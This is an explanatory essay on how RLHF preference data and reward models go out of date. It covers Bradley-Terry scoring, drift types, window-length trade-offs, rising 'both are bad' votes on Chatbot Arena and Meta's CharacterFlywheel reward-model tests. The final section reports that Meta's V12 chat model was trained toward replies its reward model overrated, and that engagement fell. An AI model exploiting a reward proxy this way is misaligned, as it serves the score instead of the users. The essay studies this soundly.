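# How preference data for AI models goes out of date when users' standards change

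## Preference data, reward models and the ways they go out of date

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn much of their manner from people's judgments of earlier answers. A developer shows someone two answers to the same prompt, asks which is better, and stores the reply. Developers call these records preference data and usually use them for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a reward model to predict how highly people would rate an answer, then train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The assistant therefore learns from predicted ratings, which may be based on judgments that are months or years old.

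People's standards can change in the meantime. An answer that impressed users in 2023 may now strike them as padded or shallow. A developer who suspects this can discard old judgments or give them less weight. That may bring the model up to date, but it may also erase values that never changed, such as a dislike of invented facts, for which the old judgments were still good evidence. The result depends on what changed, how fast it changed, and what the reward model could have learned from the old judgments.

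### From votes to scores

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes several ways of collecting preference judgments. In an early Anthropic interface, a labeler chatted with the model and marked a preference between two replies on an eight-point scale, which the researchers reduced to a win or loss for training. ChatGPT has shown ordinary users two replies side by side. The public website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) lets visitors compare two models' answers, and many products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single answer.

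These interfaces record both relative and absolute verdicts. A vote that answer A is better than answer B is a relative verdict. A thumbs-down is an absolute verdict that the answer is not good enough, regardless of the alternatives. Arena's "both are bad" button records an absolute verdict on two answers at once. Developers mostly train on relative verdicts, and as Lambert points out, the winning answer need not be correct, only better than the one next to it.

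To turn wins and losses into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized in 1952. It assigns every answer a score r and sets

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. It is trained to reduce the loss −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) on each recorded pair. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. Where people disagree about similar pairs, the gap between the scores settles near the value that reproduces their split.

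This formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score changes no predicted comparison, as Lambert notes. In statistical terms, the scores are identifiable only up to an additive constant. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) make this point about the whole family of such models in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. For a reward model, the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because people only compare answers to the same prompt. A score of 4.5 therefore does not by itself mean that an answer is good, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". The lack of an absolute scale strongly affects which changes in people's standards make a reward model stale, that is, less accurate about today's judgments because it learned from older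 ones.

### New questions or new standards

Here X is what people judge (a prompt with two answers) and Y is their verdict. Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the mix of prompts and answers that come up, while P(Y given X), the judging standard, stays the same. Concept drift is a change in P(Y given X), so the same pair of answers to the same prompt gets a different verdict. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) uses the names virtual drift and real drift for much the same division.

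Covariate shift happens all the time. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes inputs that become concentrated in one part of the familiar range from inputs that extend beyond it. The second kind occurs when people who once asked an assistant for emails start asking for entire programs. New models also cause covariate shift because their answers differ from those of older models, which is one reason developers prefer comparisons between answers from the current model family. Covariate shift doesn't make old judgments wrong, but it leaves developers with too few records for the requests and answers they now need to cover. The remedy is to collect more of those records. Deleting the old ones doesn't improve accuracy unless the model is too small to fit both old and new data.

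With concept drift, the old label is wrong by today's standards. This is easy to confuse with a change in the mix of prompts. A rising share of thumbs-down votes could come from stricter users, or from the same users asking harder questions. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, make the same point that an automatic alarm tracking a model's error rate can go off because the mix of cases changed, even if the relation between cases and labels did not. The cleanest test is to have people judge the same prompts and answers again later. Even then, if newcomers with other tastes have replaced earlier users, the pooled verdicts drift although nobody has changed their mind.

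### Stricter users and users who want something else

Concept drift itself comes in two forms that affect a reward model very differently. Suppose that people score an answer at time t by adding up its qualities, each with a weight:

r_t(answer) = w_t · φ(answer).

Here φ(answer) lists the answer's qualities, w_t lists how much people care about each, and the dot means "multiply item by item and add". People accept the answer if its score reaches a threshold c_t. Real reward models are neural networks and nothing so simple, but the linear form has a long history in Bradley-Terry statistics and makes the algebra visible. If people measure each answer by how far it clears the threshold, then

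P(A beats B) = sigmoid((r_t(A) − c_t) − (r_t(B) − c_t)) = sigmoid(w_t · (φ(A) − φ(B))).

The threshold cancels and the weights do not.

For example, two answers might be scored on accuracy and brevity. Answer A, which is accurate but long, scores 4 for accuracy and 1 for brevity. Answer B, which is shorter but less accurate, scores 2 for accuracy and 3 for brevity.

| Standard | Weights (accuracy, brevity) | Threshold | Score of A | Score of B | P(A beats B) | Good enough |
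|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1, 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 73% | both |
| Stricter threshold | 1, 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 73% | neither |
| Brevity counts for more | 0.5, 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 27% | both |

Doubling the threshold makes both answers unacceptable without changing how they compare, while swapping the weights reverses the comparison and leaves both acceptable. In general, new weights also change absolute verdicts, but the numbers here keep the two effects separate. A reward model trained only on old comparisons would still rank A and B correctly for the stricter users, but it would rank them in the wrong order for the users who now prize brevity. Pooling equal numbers of old and new votes would give a predicted preference of 50% for each answer, which is right for neither period.

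Users may change how much weight they give to some qualities and not others. If they give more weight to brevity but the same weight to accuracy, the drift is partial, and the old data are still good evidence about accuracy.

A developer who wants to track the threshold needs absolute verdicts. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, show how to combine these with comparisons. They give the labeler the option to reject every answer, and they subtract a rejection threshold from each answer's score. The chance of choosing an answer is e^R divided by 1 plus the sum of e^R over all the answers, where R is the score minus the threshold and the 1 stands for rejection. Their threshold varies with the prompt, since people tolerate less error in a factual answer than in a poem, and letting it also vary with time would be a small extension. With the numbers in the table, the original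 threshold gives 67% for A, 24% for B and 9% for rejecting both. The stricter one gives 33%, 12% and 55%, but A still gets 73% of the votes that pick a winner.

That exactness is a property of the formula, and actual voters may not behave as the formula assumes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, use a different model, in which a voter rejects both answers whenever the better one falls short of the threshold. A higher threshold then removes some comparisons from the record, and those may not be a representative sample. Suppose that people find it harder to rank two weak answers than two strong ones. As voters mark more weak pairs "both are bad", the stronger model's share of the remaining votes rises, although nobody's ranking of any pair has changed. So even if a moving threshold cancels out of each comparison, it can still change which comparisons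 a developer sees.

Chen and colleagues also distinguish a higher threshold from closer scrutiny, where a voter notices more flaws in the same answer. If closer scrutiny lowers the perceived quality of both answers equally, the votes look the same as they would after a rise in the threshold. If it lowers the perceived quality of a fluent but careless answer more than that of a plain one, the voter's preference between them can change as well.

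Absolute verdicts often go unused. HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, offered labelers the option "Neither response is valid", but according to Rho and Lee, its makers dropped the examples with that label before training. A model could learn from the remaining examples which answer is better, but not when to reject both.

### Standard responses to drift

Machine learning has methods for handling data that change, most of them developed for data other than preferences. One is drift detection, which means watching for signs of change and acting only when they appear. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes a version in which a program tracks the model's error rate and retrains the model on recent data once that rate passes a set limit. This version needs a steady supply of fresh labels, and it responds only after the model's performance has dropped.

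Sliding-window training always uses only data newer than a chosen age, all with equal weight, without waiting for an alarm that the data have changed. ADWIN (adaptive windowing), one of the methods in *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025), adjusts the window's length automatically, shortening it when the data change and lengthening it when they do not. Discounting keeps old data but gives them less weight the older they are. For a reward model, that means multiplying each comparison's loss by a factor that shrinks with the comparison's age.

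Replay, by contrast, mixes earlier data into later training to prevent forgetting, which is the loss of abilities or preferences learned earlier. *AdaptLSTM* (2026), a paper on forecasting the load on cloud computers, notes that such methods are meant for systems that must retain several distinct tasks, whereas when a single task drifts, the goal is only to stay accurate on its current version. Preference data fit neither case neatly, because a single old comparison may reflect both a dislike of invented facts, which is worth replaying, and an outdated taste for long answers, which is not.

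The remaining option is to model the change itself. Fang and colleagues mention Bradley-Terry models in which an item's score is a function of time, u(t). Old votes inform the earlier part of the curve and recent votes its end, so no votes have to be discarded. However, these models have more to estimate, and they assume a shape for the change, such as smooth rather than sudden, that may be wrong.

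### How long a window should be

Any window trades chance error against lag, and the simplest case shows how. Suppose that a developer wants to know what share of users today prefer the shorter answer to a certain kind of question. Each month brings n votes, and the true share rises by δ a month. The developer averages the last k months. The votes are then 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k − 1 months old, with a mean age of (k − 1)/2, so the average lags behind the present by δ(k − 1)/2. Chance adds a variance of σ²/(nk), where σ² is the variance of one vote, about 0.25 when opinion divides nearly evenly. Squaring the lag and adding the variance gives

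expected squared error ≈ δ²(k − 1)²/4 + σ²/(nk).

A longer window increases the first term and reduces the second. The table gives the square root of the total, in percentage points, for 100 votes a month.

| Months in window | Error if opinion moves 1 point a month | Error if it moves half a point a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 5.7 | 3.1 |

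The best window is about four months at the faster drift and about six at the slower. The exact minimum is where k²(k − 1) = 2σ²/(nδ²). At the faster drift, three or five months do nearly as well as four, but a whole year does worse than the latest month alone. More votes shorten the best window. With 1,000 votes a month and the faster drift, it falls to about two months because chance error is no longer the main problem.

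The same calculation applies to discounting. Prati and de Faria show that if each step back in time multiplies the weight by α, the data count for as much as (1 + α)/(1 − α) steps at full weight. With α = 0.6 and monthly steps, that is four months. The mean age of the data is 1.5 months, the same as for a four-month window, so the two methods have the same expected error under steady drift. They differ after a sudden change, because the window drops every old vote within four months, while the discounted average keeps giving old votes a shrinking weight for longer.

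The formula assumes independent votes, but one person may cast dozens, and those votes may be correlated. Prati and de Faria found that when a program tracks a classifier's errors, correlation cut the effective amount of data nearly ninefold on one test stream and hardly at all on another, although the larger figure may include some real drift. Correlated votes need a longer window than the table suggests.

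The analysis so far concerns a single proportion, so the four-month figure doesn't apply to training a reward model, which has to estimate preferences over every kind of prompt and answer and needs far more data. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) gives the corresponding trade-off for a classifier trained on its most recent r examples. Chance error is of order √(ν/r), where ν measures how flexible the classifier is, and drift error is of order rΔ, where Δ bounds the change from one example to the next. The best r grows with the cube root of ν/Δ², so a thousandfold increase in flexibility makes the best window ten times as long. The guaranteed error also grows tenfold. These are worst-case bounds, and the direction of these changes is more reliable than their exact size.

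In practice, nobody knows δ beforehand either. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm starts with the newest example and keeps doubling the window until the latest r examples and the latest 2r disagree by more than chance would explain. The resulting error is within a constant factor of the guarantee for the best window, and the algorithm needs no estimate of the drift. But the test requires finding the largest disagreement over every model in the family, and the two worked cases, binary classification and linear regression, are much simpler than a neural reward model.

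Preference data pose a harder problem that a better choice of k does not solve, because the best window depends on δ, and δ can differ from one quality to the next. If the weight on brevity changes every month and the weight on accuracy never changes, the best window for accuracy is all the data, while brevity needs a shorter one. Any single cutoff for the whole dataset will therefore be wrong for at least one of them.

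### Old data measured in fresh data

In *Time and the Value of Data*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2020) measure how data ages by the amount of fresh data that would do the same job. They split Reddit posts and comments from 2006 to 2018 by date and trained a small version of the language model GPT-2, with about 45 million parameters, to predict the next word. They then tested each model on text from other periods and calculated how much text from the test period would have produced an equally good model. After roughly seven years, 100 MB of text was as useful for training as about 50 MB of current text.

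Valavi and colleagues also prove that an unlimited supply of data from an outdated source is worth only a finite amount of fresh data. In the polling example, if opinion moves by one point a month, votes from five months ago are off by five points however many there are. A sample of 100 votes cast today has a typical error of the same size, so a million five-month-old votes are worth only about 100 new ones. A large dataset therefore loses a bigger fraction of its value than a small one of the same date, and no fixed rate of depreciation can describe how data age. They also show that adding old data can make a model worse. They regard deleting it as a crude remedy and reweighting it as better in principle, but find the right weights hard to determine.

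The seven-year figure is an older result about which words people write, and it should not be used as a half-life for preferences. Language changes mostly through new names and topics, so the grammar in an old post remains useful, but a preference can reverse. In the brevity example, a model with the old weights gives A a 73% chance of winning when the true figure is 27%. Its average loss on that pair is 1.04, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip, so using the old votes is worse than having no votes for that pair.

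## Chatbot Arena: stricter verdicts on unchanged models

Measuring how fast people's standards change requires models that stay the same while people keep judging them. Chatbot Arena produced a record of such judgments, though that was not its aim. Visitors write their own prompts and can vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote, so a model's reputation is unlikely to sway it. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons because it is hard to get a large crowd of strangers to apply one scoring rubric consistently.

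Many models on the site never changed. OpenAI and Anthropic publish dated versions, such as gpt-4-0314, as fixed. A model with published weights, such as llama-2-70b-chat, also stays the same after release. Chen and colleagues kept only the battles between two models of these kinds from the site's public log. They left out names such as gemini-pro, which can point to a newer model from one month to the next. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

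### Comparing each pair with itself

Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes barely changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, even though the models improved a great deal in between. Based on their ratings, a model drawn at random from the August 2024 battles would score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. If answers got that much better and people rejected them about as often as before, something else must have pushed rejections up.

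To measure that push, Chen and colleagues fit the equation

P("both are bad") = α_p + β · (months since May 2023).

Each pair of models p has its own baseline α_p, which accounts for how good the two models are. The slope β therefore reflects only how verdicts on the same two models changed over time, and the arrival of better models can't affect it. The change in verdicts could still come from changes in the judges, the prompts, the way companies ran the models or the website itself.

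The slope is 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18, on an average rejection rate of 17.1%. A simpler check uses the fourteen model pairs with 50 or more votes in each of two periods, one from May to October 2023 and the other from February to August 2024. Every one of these pairs drew more rejections, as a share of its votes, in the later period, and the overall rate went from 15.5% to 23.3%. The pairs include small open models as well as gpt-4-0613 against claude-2.0, both among the strongest models of 2023.

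The direction of the trend is more certain than its rate. Voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024, and half of the votes concern pairs that were on the site together for about two months or less, so the sixteen-month climb combines many short, overlapping periods. The few pairs with at least six months of votes give a slope of 1.10 points a month, which would be 13 points a year instead of 21.

As the share of "both are bad" votes rose, the share of votes for a winner fell and the share of ties hardly changed. Among the votes that picked a winner, the ranking held. In 2024, the model with the higher Bradley-Terry rating won about two-thirds of these votes, with a trend of 0.00 points a month. Over the 7.4 months measured, that win rate probably moved by less than two points in either direction (the 95% interval runs from −1.9 to +1.9). Rejections of both answers climbed by about 14 points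 in the same period.

### Prompts, servers, the website and the voters

Chen and colleagues repeated the estimate under many restrictions, each meant to weaken one rival explanation. The slope was positive every time.

| What else might have changed | Votes or comparison used | Rise in "both are bad" (points a month) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | All votes, adjusted for language, topic and difficulty | 1.63 |
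| Prompts | Easy English prompts with a single turn | 1.30 |
| How companies ran the models | Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
| How companies ran the models | Open-weight models | 2.12 |
| How companies ran the models | Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| The website | Within periods between 11 major page changes | 2.61 |
| The website | Within periods between all 56 page changes | 1.03 |
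| The pool of voters | Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| The pool of voters | Same voter on the same pair | 2.30 |

Prompts are the hardest of these to rule out, because the log records labels for each prompt but not its text. The difficulty labels at least have a constant meaning, since one language model applied the same written criteria to prompts from every month. By contrast, in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, instruction-following prompts appear to become much rarer in 2025, largely because the site had switched to a stricter labeling model. But the difficulty labels are still coarse, and a request for one function and a request for a whole program may both count as coding.

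The prompt features recorded in the log explain only about 2% of the variation in verdicts within a pair. Chen and colleagues calculate that if unrecorded features affected the trend as strongly as the recorded ones, all prompt features together would have to explain 23% of the variation to account for the whole rise. That would be a lot for a single yes-or-no vote, but the true share can't be measured from the log. Prompts that recur often would be a better test, but their slope of 1.61 has a standard error of 0.96, so the true slope could easily be zero.

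A company can also change how it runs a fixed model, for example by using a new system prompt or a lower limit on answer length. Such changes would often alter how much the model writes. Only eight of 40 models that Chen and colleagues checked kept a stable answer length. Answers from llama-3-70b-instruct grew by about 6% a month although its weights were fixed, so either the setup or the mix of requests was changing. Pairs of length-stable models have a slope of 1.16, a third below the main estimate. These pairs involve different models and months, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the setup. But together with the slope of 1.10 for the longest-running pairs, the lower slope suggests that the true rate may be nearer one point a month than two.

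Changes to the website are a less likely explanation. When its code changed, the rejection rate moved up or down by about 1.6 points on average, no more than it did at dates picked for comparison. But on August 7, 2024, traffic surged and the rejection rate jumped. Excluding that last week lowers the slope to 1.56.

That leaves the voters, who could have become stricter or been replaced by stricter people. Both seem to have happened. Among the 24,508 voters who appear in the log over at least a month, the rate at which a given voter rejected the same models rose by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers also became stricter, with their first vote 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later they joined.

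Each "voter" here is a network address. Several people in an office may share one, and a regular visitor on a new network looks like a newcomer. This puts some people in the wrong group, but it would not make both groups look stricter if nobody had changed.

Chen and colleagues explain the pattern with psychologist Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, which says that people judge a thing against a reference formed by their experience of similar things. Newcomers would then arrive with a higher standard because they had already used better AI elsewhere. The reference seems to move slowly, since being assigned a strong model by Arena in one battle didn't make voters harsher in the next. But the average quality of the models on Arena rose almost in a straight line over time, so the data cannot separate the effect of better AI from that of anything else that grew over those months.

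### Correcting for the drift with unchanged models

Eighteen of the unchanged models had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. "Both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month across these eighteen models, and the rise was significant for seventeen of them. A company that followed only its own model would have concluded that the model was getting worse.

Chen and colleagues show how to avoid that mistake. For each model, they use the unchanged pairs that don't include it to estimate how far each month's rejections were above or below the starting level. They then subtract that amount from the verdicts on the model's own pairs. This reduces the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still show a significant rise and one a significant fall.

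Suppose rejections of a product rise from 15% in January to 22% in July, while rejections of the reference pairs rise by six points. The general shift then accounts for six points of the product's seven-point rise, and the other point is specific to the product. Subtracting the same number of points from every pair is reasonable in this data, because rejections rose at nearly the same rate in the weakest, middle and strongest thirds of the pairs, by between 1.63 and 1.76 points a month. The same subtraction would not work for a product that people almost never reject.

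The success of this correction is good evidence against hidden changes to particular models. It is weaker evidence of a change in the judges, because harder prompts across the whole site would also raise rejections for every model, and the subtraction would remove that rise too. Chen and colleagues recommend a stricter reference, a set of saved prompts and answers that people judge again in each period. Developers would probably have to maintain their own references anyway, because the site may retire a model once a newer one in the same series is available, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

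### How long each kind of label lasts

The main consequence for developers is that absolute labels, such as "good enough", need a date. A voter in 2024 was more likely to reject an answer that a similar voter had accepted in 2023. If a developer pools labels from both years, a model trained on them learns a standard between the two.

The window formula from the previous section uses each trend to calculate the age at which labels become too old to use. For the absolute verdict, the drift is 1.71 points and the variance is 0.171 × 0.829, or about 0.14. For the relative verdict, the best estimate of the drift is zero, which would mean no label is ever too old. A more cautious estimate is the edge of the interval, 1.9 points over 7.4 months, or 0.26 points a month. The variance for this verdict is about 0.22. With 100 labels of each kind a month, the expected errors in percentage points are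 as follows.

| Months in window | Error for "both are bad" | Error for the stronger model's share, at the edge of its interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 9.5 | 2.0 |

The best window is about three months for the absolute verdict and nine or more for the relative one. A developer who kept a year of data for both would do nearly as well as possible on the relative verdict but very badly on the absolute one. The three-month figure doesn't depend much on the exact drift rate, since 1.1 points a month gives about the same answer. The amount of data matters more, and with 1,000 labels a month the best windows shrink to one or two months for the absolute verdict and four or five for the relative one at the edge of its interval. As before, a reward model would need longer windows.

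A window may not be the best treatment for the absolute labels. If reference pairs show how far the standard moved each month, a developer can keep the old labels, which still carry information about which answers are better, and set a different acceptance threshold for each month. This works if users have raised their threshold rather than started scrutinizing answers more closely, since closer scrutiny can lower the ratings of some answers more than others.

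### How far the comparisons can be trusted

The flat line for comparisons covers less than eight months. Before that, during 2023, the stronger model's share of the winning votes fell as far as 9.4 points below its May level. From December 2023 onward it stayed four to six points below that level. Few people voted in those early months and few models were available, so the fall may be partly noise, but it may also be real. If people's reasons for preferring one answer changed most while chatbots were new to them, 2024 would be the wrong year to look for that change.

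Another difficulty is that the share of votes for a winner between a given pair of models fell by almost two percentage points a month in 2024. If the lost votes had mostly been on weak answers that were hard to rank, the stronger model's share of the remaining votes for a winner would have risen, but that share stayed flat. The lost comparisons may have been much like the others, as Chen and colleagues' reading requires, or a real decline in agreement about the ranking may have canceled the rise.

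Most important for training, a pooled share can stay the same while the underlying preferences change. Suppose the stronger model gives the longer answer in half of the pairs and the shorter one in the other half. If people start to prefer shorter answers, the stronger model might lose five points in the first half and gain five in the second. Its overall share would not change, but a reward model trained on the old votes would now overrate length in both halves.

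Chen and colleagues acknowledge that individual pairs may have moved in opposite directions. Without the text of the answers, they can't check whether people changed their minds about tone, accuracy or refusals. But the log contains the length of both answers, so a researcher could test whether longer answers won less often over time. Chen and colleagues use the lengths only to adjust their estimates and to check how companies ran the models.

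The closest thing to a direct test is LMArena's analysis of later votes, from April to July 2025. It found that the effects of an answer's style, such as its length and formatting, on votes were "fairly stable". That supports the idea that comparisons keep their meaning, though three months is short and style is only one of the things people care about.

The same data show that votes can change even when users' tastes don't. In May 2025 the site launched a new interface that let visitors continue a conversation after voting. Two new models then replied, with the previous winner's answer included in the conversation. About 30% of votes came from these later rounds, and in them every Gemini model did worse than in the first round. The drop was smaller when the earlier answer had also come from a Gemini model. A developer who saw only the votes might think people's tastes in Gemini's answers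 had changed, when the site had changed what it was asking them to judge.

A cleaner test would compare how people judged the same prompt in different years, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes that prompts in the 2025 release almost never recur across pairs of models. In April 2026 Arena released every leaderboard it had published, so a researcher could instead check whether the gaps between models that stayed listed for a long time widened or closed after 2024. This test is rougher because each gap summarizes many prompts and could hide changes that cancel out.

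### After August 2024

The log that Chen and colleagues used ends in August 2024, before the first models that reason at length before answering. Later figures look quite different. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a talk on Arena's data, Gostev (2026) looks only at battles between the top 25 models. The share of "both are bad" votes in those battles fell from 17–20% before reasoning models to about 12% after OpenAI's o1 and about 9% by early 2026.

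The top 25 are different models each year, so the 9% reflects both better answers and any change in people's standards. It doesn't show that people became easier to please. Up to August 2024, improvement and rising strictness roughly canceled out across the site. Since then, either models have improved faster than standards have risen, or standards have risen more slowly than before. Only votes on unchanged models could distinguish these explanations, and Gostev's figures don't isolate those votes. He thinks standards kept changing, and he attributes a later rise in dissatisfaction with quantitative tasks to higher expectations and different prompts, not worse models.

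The rate may also differ outside Arena. Its voters choose to compare AI models, and they probably try new ones sooner than most people. Someone who uses a single assistant for recipes and emails may raise their standards more slowly. Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment to investigate the cause as well as the rate. Researchers would give some people stronger AI and others weaker AI for the same tasks, then have everyone rate the same saved answers, asking both which is better and whether each is acceptable.

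Since July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, Arena has also ranked models with reward models based on millions of its users' preferences. Gostev counts about 5.5 million votes on text since 2023, so a text reward model trained on millions of them probably uses votes from both well before and well after the rise of reasoning models. If people's reasons for preferring one answer to another changed over that time, the ranking would still partly reflect older tastes.

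## Meta's social chat models: reward models tested on later feedback

Researchers can check directly whether a reward model is out of date by testing it on judgments people made after its training data ended. Meta did this with the reward models for its AI characters, which people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of the chat model, V1 to V15, built from Meta's Llama 3.1 and released between March 2024 and March 2025. The public launch came in July 2024, after V7.

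Each version went through the same cycle. The team gathered conversations with the latest model. Trained annotators then chose the more engaging reply from each pair of replies. The team retrained the reward model on all the comparisons so far and used it to train the next version. For "static" comparisons, annotators read an existing conversation and ranked possible replies to its last message. For "interactive" ones, they chatted with the character and ranked two replies at every turn.

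### Four reward models and four batches

The comparisons arrived in dated batches, so Nie and colleagues could test each reward model on every batch, including later ones. Each model's score is the share of pairs in which it rated the annotator's choice higher. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Comparisons | Reward model's data end on | Sept. 23 batch | Oct. 18 batch | Nov. 18 batch | Dec. 29 batch |
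|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Sept. 23 | 0.725 | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.575 |
| Static | Oct. 18 | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.557 | 0.555 |
| Static | Nov. 18 | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.725 | 0.619 |
| Static | Dec. 29 | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.742 |
| Interactive | Sept. 23 | 0.608 | 0.503 | 0.500 | 0.513 |
| Interactive | Oct. 18 | 0.634 | 0.644 | 0.510 | 0.521 |
| Interactive | Nov. 18 | 0.645 | 0.624 | 0.628 | 0.546 |
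| Interactive | Dec. 29 | 0.644 | 0.631 | 0.648 | 0.669 |

Each row is a reward model, and each column is a set of feedback it was tested on. The September model matches annotators' choices on 72.5% of the static pairs from September, but on only 57.2% of those from October, 25 days later. On October's interactive pairs, it does no better than chance.

Nie and colleagues also report a pooled score across all the batches, 0.652 for the September model on static pairs. That looks better only because, judging by the numbers, about half of the pool comes from September or earlier. A developer who looked only at the pooled score would miss how badly the model does on new feedback.

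### A sudden drop without further decline

The September model lost 15 points in the first 25 days and nothing measurable in the next ten weeks. If standards had drifted steadily, it should have kept getting worse. Its interactive scores were already at chance, so they could fall further only if preferences reversed, but its static scores did not fall, even though they had room to.

Adding October's data also didn't raise the score on November's static pairs, which is 56% for both the September and October models. The November model scores somewhat higher, 61.9%, on the batch that followed it. It had both more data and newer data than the earlier models, and either could be the reason.

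These scores suggest that each batch had its own peculiarities, and Nie and colleagues think so too. The release dates fit this explanation, because Meta released one new version of the chat model between each batch and the next (V10 on September 30, V11 on October 25 and V12 on November 25). V10 could also add pictures to the conversation without being asked. The annotators were probably looking at kinds of replies that the older reward models had not been trained on.

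A change in the annotators' standards could also produce a sudden drop, but it would have to be enormous. Suppose that October's pairs were of the same kind as September's, and that annotators now reversed their verdict on a share f of them, regardless of whether the reward model had been getting those right. The September model's accuracy would become

0.725(1 − f) + 0.275f,

which equals 0.572 when f is 0.34. So a third of all verdicts would have flipped in under a month. No single ranking could then satisfy both batches, because being right about a flipped pair in October means being wrong about it in September. A reward model that did as well as before on the other pairs would average about 65% across the two batches. The October model actually averages 71.8% on them.

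The later models show much the same pattern. In twelve cases, a reward model is tested on a batch older than the newest one it trained on. It beats the first model trained on that older batch in nine of them and loses by at most two points in the other three, so the new labels evidently don't contradict the old ones much. For example, the December model scores 74.2% on September's static pairs, against 72.5% for the September model.

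This points to covariate shift (a change in what people judge) more than concept drift (a change in how they judge it). It doesn't rule out concept drift, because a reward model takes the replies as input and could learn one standard for September's style of reply and another for December's. Having December's annotators judge some of September's pairs would have made it much clearer whether standards had changed.

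### Whether the reward models had seen the test pairs

The reward models' scores on their own batches may be too high. Nie and colleagues keep test conversations separate from training ones when they compare versions of the chat model, but they don't state that they did the same for the pairs behind these accuracy scores. If a reward model had trained on some of the pairs in its own test, the drop to the next batch would look larger than it was, and the steady scores on old batches would partly reflect memorization.

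Another of their experiments gives some reason for suspicion. Three annotators judged each pair in a sample, which the team split into training and test sets. On test pairs with one randomly chosen label, training raised the reward model's accuracy from 59.0% to 60.2% at best. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, it rose from 66.8% to 71.0%. But in the main experiment, adding a whole batch raised accuracy on that batch by 12 to 17 points. This is only a hint, because the amounts of data and label quality may differ. The reward models also can't have memorized most of their pairs, or they would score well above 75%.

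The low scores on later batches don't have this problem, because those comparisons were collected after the models were trained. So the finding that old reward models predict new feedback badly is better supported than the exact size of the drop.

Keeping the old data clearly did little harm to accuracy on old batches. But the experiment did not include a reward model trained only on recent batches, so the scores don't show whether dropping September's comparisons would have improved the predictions for December.

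### Annotators, users and the failure of V12

Nie and colleagues credit the agreement between batches to their annotation guidelines, which they changed as little as possible. That is plausible, but it makes these comparisons a poor guide to whether users' standards changed, because trained annotators with constant instructions are meant to keep applying the same standard. If Instagram users tired of a certain kind of joke, the annotators might go on rewarding it until someone rewrote the instructions. The team did adjust the guidelines after V12, to curb an excess of emojis.

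The team measures users' reactions with A/B tests, in which about 10% of users get the new version for a week and another 10% keep the old one. "Engagement depth" is the average amount of use among people who used the characters at all. Before release, the team also calculates a win rate, which is how often the reward model ranks the new version's reply above the old version's, for both ordinary users' conversations and internal ones.

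| Version | Win rate, user conversations | Win rate, internal conversations | Change in engagement depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| V11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +18.2% |
| V12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | −2.9% |
| V13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +19.4% |
| V14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +11.2% |
| V15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +5.0% |

V12 had the highest win rate of any version on user conversations, but people used it less. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed V12 toward replies that the reward model scored too highly. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%.

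Nie and colleagues' own results don't support that limit very well. V11 and V14 both exceeded it and did well with users, although they describe V14 as having stayed within it. The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign. It was 27 points for V12 and no more than 11 for the others in the table. Neither rule is well tested, because there was only one failure.

The failure is consistent with the reward models' poor scores on later batches. Training a chat model against a reward model changes the chat model's replies, and the reward model is least reliable on replies unlike those it learned from. When V12 came out on November 25, the newest reward model in the table was from November 18, and it later matched annotators' choices on only 54.6% of the next batch's interactive pairs. A reward model can therefore go out of date because of the training it is used for, even if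 nobody's taste has changed.

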